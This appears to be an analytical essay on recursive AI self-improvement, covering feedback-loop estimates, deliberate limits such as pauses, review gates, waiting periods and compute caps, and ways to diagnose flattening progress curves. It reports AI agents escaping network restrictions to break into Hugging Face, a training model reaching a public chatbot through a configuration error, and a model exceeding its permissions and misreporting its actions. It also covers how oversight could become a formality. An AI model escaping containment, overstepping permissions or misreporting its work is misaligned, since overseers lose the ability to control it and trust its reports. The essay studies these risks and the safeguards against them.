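In a guest post in September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a total of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a total at the top of that range if Kwa's uplift replaces the one from the staff survey and labour has a weight of 0.55. Much of the gap between 0.2 and 0.56 can therefore come from how much one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity.

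Naam puts more weight on how AI performs in real research. Inside OpenAI, models completed without human help 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, whereas extrapolating from benchmarks would put that length at roughly four hours. He acknowledges that the tasks are not directly comparable. These numbers are good evidence that models still need supervision, but a model that needs frequent correction can save a researcher a lot of time.

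Naam also expects diminishing returns to persist after full automation. In an October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that parallel agents can solve many problems quickly but add much less on the hardest ones, although he would like more experimental data. One of his arguments in a November post, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, is that no acceleration is visible. METR's report has since weakened that argument, but a doubling of the pace fits a moderately strong loop better than a runaway one.

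Forecasts for the period after full automation are more optimistic about the loop. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate the 900-fold increase in research labour from the 2024 interviews while holding compute constant. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would then deliver more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would deliver more than ten.

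In their simulation, AI already does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles research labour. AI currently contributes much less. On the 9% estimate, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes staff about 3.7 times as productive instead of multiplying labour by ten. Both calculations can therefore be right, since a loop can be too weak today and strong enough after full automation.

Much of their main result comes from the initial jump in speed. They assume that software has recently doubled in efficiency every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, so software alone would need 24 doublings to produce three years of progress. Their median estimate is that full automation makes software progress eight times as fast. At that pace, 24 doublings would take nine months, even with no further acceleration.

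The jump depends on how well labour can replace compute. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution at 1, which means there is no limit to how much extra labour can speed up progress. If the elasticity were 0.71 and labour and compute had equal weights, 900 times the labour would make progress only 4.8 times as fast, and the 24 doublings would take 15 months. Even unlimited labour could not cut this to less than about a year. This calculation does not refute the eightfold figure, which they based partly on surveys of researchers, some of whom expected more. But it shows how much the forecast depends on a parameter that nobody has measured well. They also assume that people never slow the work down, for example by pausing to understand new developments or check that they are safe.

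After the jump, the simulation accelerates further if each doubling of research input more than doubles software quality. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2 doublings of quality per doubling of input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They think progress would probably speed up at first, then slow as software approached its limits, but they have little confidence in the exact numbers.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes the limit on experiments more directly. Automating coding makes it faster to set up experiments, but a company soon has more experiments ready than it has compute to run. After that, improvements in coding matter less and less. The company can still progress faster by choosing better experiments and learning more from each one, so the forecast depends mainly on how quickly AI improves at this skill, called research taste.

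With the model's median settings from December 2025, better taste alone was not enough to make each doubling of AI's effect on research speed faster than the one before. Each doubling would take 20% longer, so if the first took three months, the tenth would take about 15. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings got faster. The AI Futures Project based its estimate of how quickly taste improves on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn's later measurements point to faster improvement in taste.

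The AI Futures Model also lets the supply of compute grow, whereas Davidson and Houlden hold it fixed. A company in the model can therefore keep speeding up as long as it keeps getting more chips, even when better taste alone would not be enough.

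## Limits kept on purpose

A company can ease a shortage of reviewers or chips by spending more money, and sometimes by using better AI. But people can also set limits on purpose. A laboratory can require people to approve every new model even when an automatic check would be faster, and a law can cap the chips that companies use for experiments even when they could buy more. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* notes that waiting for compute already causes natural delays, which temper the race between companies. If AI researchers learned to make progress without waiting, only a deliberate limit could replace those delays.

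A deliberate limit, like a shortage, slows the loop only if every route from proposal to successor passes through it. The people who set the limit can usually remove it, so they also have to keep it when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI accepts the general idea of deliberate limits. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company thinks nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely.

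### OpenAI's pause and reviews

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped the restrictions on their internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

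On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later. But the run failed to stop automatically and continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as admitting that this failure caused confusion about whether anyone should stop the run. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

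According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, practical use by staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

The review before staff use matters most for a self-improvement loop, because a model can help researchers build its successor whether or not customers can buy it. In the best-known decision, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and misreported what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Holding back a release loses sales but does not by itself stop researchers from using the model. Even the review before staff use may not cover every use, because OpenAI also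 uses models inside the isolated research environments.

OpenAI also limits work at the experiment stage by requiring every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a system called Control Room enforces this rule by checking each request for model output. It can cut off a job within 35 seconds, and if Control Room itself fails, no job gets any output. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

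Almost every agent experiment at OpenAI must therefore go through Control Room, but this doesn't necessarily slow the experiments down. If one safety case can cover a thousand similar jobs, people need to read only one document and the experiments proceed as quickly as before.

### What the safeguards cost in time

The two pauses total about 25 days. They did not stop all research, but some work stayed paused for longer while OpenAI moved it to more secure systems. OpenAI says its requirements slow releases but does not say by how many days. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not disclosed how often Control Room stops jobs or how many alerts are false. Outsiders therefore can't calculate review capacity as He and colleagues did from pull requests.

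The effect of monitoring on compute is clearer. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. If this applied to all research compute and OpenAI had no spare chips, it could do about 83% as much work with the same hardware. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, progress would be about 8% slower. The actual slowdown should be smaller, since monitoring doesn't cover all research compute.

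An 11-day pause delays later progress by at most about 11 days and doesn't change the pace once work resumes. A permanent 20% overhead, or a review that every generation must wait for, slows every round of self-improvement.

### A waiting period between models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed the danger of misaligned agents working together. He proposed that outside evaluators get employee-like access to AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

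The September essay set no numerical cap on any stage. Evaluators could check whether a company keeps to a limit, but a company could let evaluators in without slowing down.

The follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that includes a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which starts when training ends.

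This rule limits how soon one model can help build the next, so it lengthens the delay T in Burtsev's formula. The table shows the minimum doubling time of the feedback, in months, assuming the whole wait adds to T and each round returns 1.5 times the original effect.

| Delay without the rule | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6.8 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| 2 months | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
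| 1 month | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 6.8 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference to a loop that takes four months, but it matters more as the loop gets faster. Even if everything else happened instantly, the doubling time would be about five months with a 90-day wait and 24 days with a 14-day wait. Either wait would rule out a singularity in Ord's sense.

Better ideas can still weaken the limit, because the rule controls the length of a round but not the gain from it. To cancel a 90-day wait in the four-month loop, the effect returned by each round would have to rise from 1.5 to about 2. A company could also avoid the limit by making a series of small upgrades, none of which counts as much more capable, unless the rule considers their combined effect. The safety exemption may also be a loophole, since an experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better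 researcher.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime, so the company probably loses less than six weeks of progress. If algorithmic efficiency still triples every year, six weeks of research would make the eventual run about 14% more efficient. But Anthropic is doing less research than it otherwise would, because it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

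### Limits on how capable a model may be

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a different proposal, under which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only when developers show that their safeguards are adequate. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they would measure progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and by other evaluations. The conditions for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how reliably overseers can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

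This would limit how capable the successor could be, no matter how many experiments were run or changes accepted. Capability would stop rising at the threshold until the safeguards caught up. Better ideas per experiment would get a company to the threshold sooner, but not past it.

A company could still improve a model beyond a limit set by perplexity, because perplexity misses gains from later training and reasoning. A company at the limit would have a strong incentive to pursue those gains. The other evaluations would have to detect them, and people would have to keep making those evaluations harder.

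Once a company reached the threshold, its pace would depend on safety research. If AI speeds up work on monitoring as much as work on capabilities, the limit might cause little delay. The delay could be longer, though, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, and would let a government agency set the thresholds and block models that lack matching safeguards. But his essay doesn't say what the thresholds should be, and Altman calls his own proposal a high-level idea, so neither proposal limits anything yet.

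### Caps on research compute

Tadepalli's finding that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that capping research compute would be a more direct limit. Trials need chips, so a company could not easily get around the cap by adding reviewers or agents.

How much a cap on research compute would slow progress depends on how well labour can replace compute. By Greenblatt's formula, a company would have to lose 79% of its research compute to halve its pace of progress. Each further doubling of researcher uplift would require another 57% cut to keep it at that pace. If labour and compute are complements, a cap is much stronger, because halving research compute halves the ceiling on progress, however many AI researchers the company runs.

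Choosing better experiments would make the cap less effective in either case. If the trend in research taste that Jaffe and Sherburn measured held in real laboratories, a company could soon learn far more from the same chips. A regulator would have to keep tightening the cap or treat it as a delay of some months.

Enforcement is also difficult because the same chips can run experiments, train a final model or serve customers. A company could test a new method during a final training run, or give customers two versions of a model and compare the results. Inspectors would have to determine what each job is for, which probably requires the kind of access that Amodei wants for evaluators.

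### Cost, rivals and formal approval

These limits all delay benefits as well as risks. Amodei acknowledges this, noting that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers use it well. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. Anthropic says its current delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, though that count doesn't show how much safer the company became.

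A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether rivals follow comparable standards. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* points to the same pressure at Anthropic, whose 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends. The problem is worse in Burtsev's example of two laboratories, because improvements from one can keep the other's loop going.

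Competition can also loosen existing limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the safety framework OpenAI adopted in 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that common rules would let companies be careful without falling behind. Fewer companies may need to agree than it seems, because two American companies dominate the frontier, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He adds that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold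 War playbook". Amodei would start with American law and rely on export controls to hold China back. That might work while the American lead is large, and the law would give companies legal cover for coordination that they can't easily arrange among themselves.

The last objection is that a limit can formally remain in place after it has stopped limiting anything. Suppose ten reviewers have 400 working hours a week between them. With 100 safety cases to judge, they can spend four hours on each, and with 1,000 they can spend only 24 minutes. In a study by He and colleagues, written comments became rarer when the volume of code tripled, and safety reviewers would also be tempted to comment less. The September incident shows that an alert and a prompt human response are not enough either. A month earlier, OpenAI had told its teams to pause suspicious activity if they could not establish within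 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm.

Outside rules can become formalities too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks a determined company could probably game any requirement for risk reports, and that mandatory tests may have no force. He also says the evaluators now inside the companies lack full employee-like access because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

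A fixed wait between the end of training and the start of use is easier to enforce than a good review, because an inspector needs only the two dates. But time alone doesn't make a model safe. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cites former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who thinks pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. This approach is more sensible than a fixed wait but harder to check.

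Companies can keep reviews serious by placing them where there are few decisions. A laboratory may test thousands of changes for every model it puts into use, so people can spend weeks reviewing each model even if they could never read every change. As research speeds up, however, each review covers more changes. Occasional refusals are the clearest sign that such reviews still work. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is one example. Another is Anthropic's delay of the full internal use of a frontier model, which bears more directly on AI self-improvement.

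## Telling a capacity limit from other causes of a flat curve

A curve of AI progress can flatten because of a shortage of reviewers or chips, a deliberate limit, problems that get harder, or tests that no longer register improvement. The cause matters because adding reviewers or chips relieves a shortage, helps less with harder problems, and does not fix a bad test.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What was scarce | Was it fixed? | Changes tested or adopted | Gain per change | Was the limit lifted? |
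|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company studied by He and colleagues | Reviewers' time | No, the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold | Pull requests rose 3.1-fold | Unknown, with a steady share of reverts | Partly, through AI review and fewer human comments |
| Security reports to open-source projects | Maintainers' time | Probably, as many are volunteers | Reports far outnumbered fixes | Unknown | No |
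| NanoGPT speedrun, human contestants | Good ideas | No | Records came slightly more often | Fell to about a ninth | No |
| NanoGPT speedrun, METR's agents | Good ideas and test runs | Test runs were, at $10,000 per model | Up to about 650 variants | Small, with a total of 1.5% at best | No |
| Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment | People's judgement | No, an automatic score replaced it | Many more trials | Unknown, but the total result rose from 0.23 to 0.97 | Yes, for problems with a sound test |
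| Research at four leading labs, 2014–2024 | Possibly compute | No, it grew quickly | Unknown | Unknown | Repeatedly, by buying chips |
| Anthropic's research in 2026 | Review time and compute | No, both grew | Eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | Unknown, but the overall pace roughly doubled | Partly, through AI review and more chips |
| OpenAI's September pause | Permission to train | Yes, for 11 days | None on the most capable models | Not applicable | Yes, on 1 October |

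The gain per change is unknown in most rows, so it is hard to tell whether a capacity limit or harder problems caused a flat curve. It is known for the speedrun, where the number of records did not fall much but the gain from each fell sharply, which suggests that the problems got harder. The software company was short of reviewers, but it merged more changes with less human review, so its curve never flattened.

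### Signs of each cause

Suppose a laboratory's agents propose ten times as many changes as they did a year ago, but its benchmark scores rise no faster. Four signs can help identify the cause.

| Sign | Capacity limit | Harder problems | Worn-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals waiting for a trial or a reviewer | Pile up | Need not pile up | Need not pile up |
| Gain per tested change | Holds up | Falls | Seems to fall |
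| Extra capacity | Restores speed | Helps less | Barely moves the score |
| A harder test | Shows the same flattening | Shows the same flattening | Shows continued progress |

A queue can give an early warning. In a simple model with random arrivals and varying review times, the average time a change spends waiting and under review is

1 / (review capacity − arrivals)

Review delays rise steeply before output stops growing. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and review times, if reviewers can judge 80 changes a week, the average time from submission to decision is about eight hours when 60 arrive, 42 hours when 76 arrive and a full week when 79 arrive. Above 80, the queue keeps growing.

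*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. The average number of pull requests under review equals the number arriving per week times the weeks each one spends in review, so these figures imply about 3.8 times as many under review. The teams still merged nearly twice as many, so a longer queue doesn't prove that output has stopped rising. The pull requests were also about 2.5 times as large, which could explain some of the extra review time.

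A short review queue doesn't prove much either, because reviewers can shorten it by reading less. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that the growing load can tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip reviews. It also describes StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. Such a company has no human review queue, but only its defect rate can show whether it has removed a bottleneck or just stopped checking.

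The gain per change can also be misleading. If agents submit many poor proposals and the laboratory tests a random selection, the average gain falls even though good ideas are as plentiful as before. The laboratory could check for this by comparing the gains over time from proposals by the same source, such as its best researchers.

The most direct check is to add capacity for a while. In the worked example at the start, reviewers judged 80 changes a week and accepted 20, each worth 0.5%, for a weekly gain of 10.5%. If the laboratory raises review capacity to 140 and the waiting proposals are equally good, the gain rises to about 19%. If the waiting proposals are worth only 0.1% each when accepted, it rises to about 12%. The extra capacity has to go to the stage that is limiting progress. Testing could handle only 150 changes a week, so raising review capacity above 150 would add nothing,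 and the laboratory might wrongly conclude that it had run out of good ideas.

### When the test is worn out

A falling gain per change could mean that the problems are harder or that the test has little room left at the top. Only a harder test can separate the two. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and this small gain roughly halved the distance to that ceiling. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year.

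METR's time-horizon test measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. Its estimate becomes very uncertain once a model solves most of the longest tasks, because too few unsolved tasks remain to set an upper bound. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. This uncertainty can produce an apparent acceleration as easily as an apparent plateau.

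Harder tests are expensive. METR measures how long a task takes people by paying programmers at least $50 an hour to do it, so one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find someone with the right skills who was willing to do it.

Test saturation has already affected judgements about self-improvement. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but with reduced confidence because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR later found that the report had understated the acceleration.

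A test can also measure the wrong thing even when its scores still have room to rise. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Scores on such a test could rise without any progress in useful work.

### How causes combine and hide each other

Harder problems can create a capacity limit, because smaller gains take more test runs to confirm. If the average gain halves, each change takes four times as many runs to test. A laboratory with a fixed number of runs can then test only a quarter as many changes, each worth half as much on average, so progress falls to an eighth of its old speed. The laboratory's queue would grow while the gain per change fell, and it would need eight times as many runs to regain its old speed.

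A worn-out test uses up capacity in the same way. Suppose a change would raise the score by 2 points on a fresh test but by only 0.2 on the old one. If both tests are equally noisy, confirming the improvement on the old test takes 100 times as many runs. The laboratory might order more chips when a better test would be much cheaper.

Growing capacity can hide a limit. Suppose a laboratory doubles its test capacity every year and every test slot is always full. If the gain per change holds up, progress speeds up because the laboratory has more chips, though outsiders may credit the self-improvement loop. More proposals from better AI don't help unless the proposals are also better. The limit becomes visible only when chip deliveries slow down. If the gain per change instead halves every year, the added capacity offsets the decline and progress stays steady, so the curve shows neither the shortage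 of capacity nor the harder problems.

A curve can also flatten after a one-time jump in compute. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in capability with Claude Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. Progress would then look slow, even if AI was contributing as much to research as before.

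### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

If AI speeds up research in general, public records of discoveries should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined such records in three fields and found very different patterns.

Disclosures of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. In Firefox it rose from 210 to 342, and Microsoft was on course for about 2.5 times its 2025 total. By early August, the US national database had already recorded as many vulnerabilities as in all of 2025. The rise was smaller for more serious flaws, and smaller still for flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. Those rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while all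 recorded flaws rose by 45%. But exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so that gap may narrow.

Mathematics had probably accelerated, but METR found this hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. On established lists of open problems, AI had contributed to three solutions in 2026.

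Progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. METR tracked seven records, including the NanoGPT speedrun, data compression and the chess program Stockfish, which has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. None showed a change comparable to those in the other two fields.

METR suggests four reasons for the differences, and three of them resemble the causes of a flat curve. People may have spent far more on running AI to find security flaws, which is a difference in capacity. Some problems may be harder for AI. Some fields may have poor data, which would hide an acceleration as a worn-out test does. The fourth reason is secrecy, since AI companies have good reason not to publish better training methods. The records can't show which of these explanations is right because they list successes but not how many ideas people tried. For example, the compression record has not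 moved since October 2023, which could simply mean that few people are working on it.

AI proofs in the autumn of 2026 strengthened the finding on mathematics. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which appears on three of METR's lists: Hilbert's problems, Smale's problems and the Millennium Prize Problems. Only one Millennium problem had been solved since 2000. One more solution isn't enough to estimate a rate, but together with the other AI proofs of that autumn, it makes an acceleration in mathematics hard to doubt.

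In algorithms, even a major theoretical result may have little practical effect. Suppose the best known method for some problem takes time that grows as the square of a list's length, and AI finds a method that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, the new method saves less than 2% of the time, even if each step takes no longer than before. Such a result could overturn a long-standing assumption without improving any of the practical records that METR tracked.

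Practical gains inside companies are easier to miss. A footnote in METR's note cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that piece accounted for only about 5% of the training time. Many such improvements could add up without appearing in any public record. METR's later findings at Anthropic fit this explanation, but they don't show how much of the speed-up came from better algorithms.

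### What laboratories could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that AI companies could track, several of which would help to identify a capacity limit. One is how researchers divide their time, including how much they spend reviewing AI output. Another is the share of AI-written code and analyses with defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed them. If output grows much faster than review time and defects become more common in lightly reviewed work, human review is not keeping pace. Companies would need to check random samples, since people may give the riskiest changes the closest review.

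A list of what AI systems may do without approval would show whether every change still needs human approval. But as Chan and colleagues note, written permissions may not match practice, and people may approve actions as a formality.

Two of the other metrics are how a company divides its compute between activities and what share of its research spending goes on compute. A rising compute share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or that chips have become more expensive or training runs larger. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI could automate most research tasks while one human activity, such as setting the direction of research, still limited the pace of progress. Automating that activity could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

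In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the data needed to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop, above all the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the shares of research spending that go to staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on the share spent running AI researchers. Growth in total research effort is the average growth of the inputs on a logarithmic scale, weighted by spending. Suppose staff take 25% of spending and double in a year, experiment compute takes 60% and triples, and compute for AI researchers takes 15% and grows tenfold. Total effort then grows about 3.2-fold. If algorithmic efficiency later improves more slowly while effort keeps growing at that rate, the problems have probably become harder. A shortage of inputs is more likely if growth in effort slows too.

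Like Ho and Whitfill, Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help show which input matters more now. If compute has two-thirds of the weight and the elasticity of substitution is 1, doubling researchers makes progress 1.26 times as fast, and doubling compute 1.59 times as fast.

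The survey would provide much less evidence about a distant ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.41 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 1.38 times as fast at 0.71, a difference too small for any manager to judge. The answers would differ clearly only if the question were about something like 100 times as many researchers, which no manager has experienced.

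None of the 14 metrics directly measures how long proposals wait or how much each tested change adds. A laboratory could log both automatically, along with the number of changes it tests and the share it accepts. To protect its methods, it could publish only how these figures change from quarter to quarter, which would still show whether the queue is growing and whether the gain per tested change is falling.
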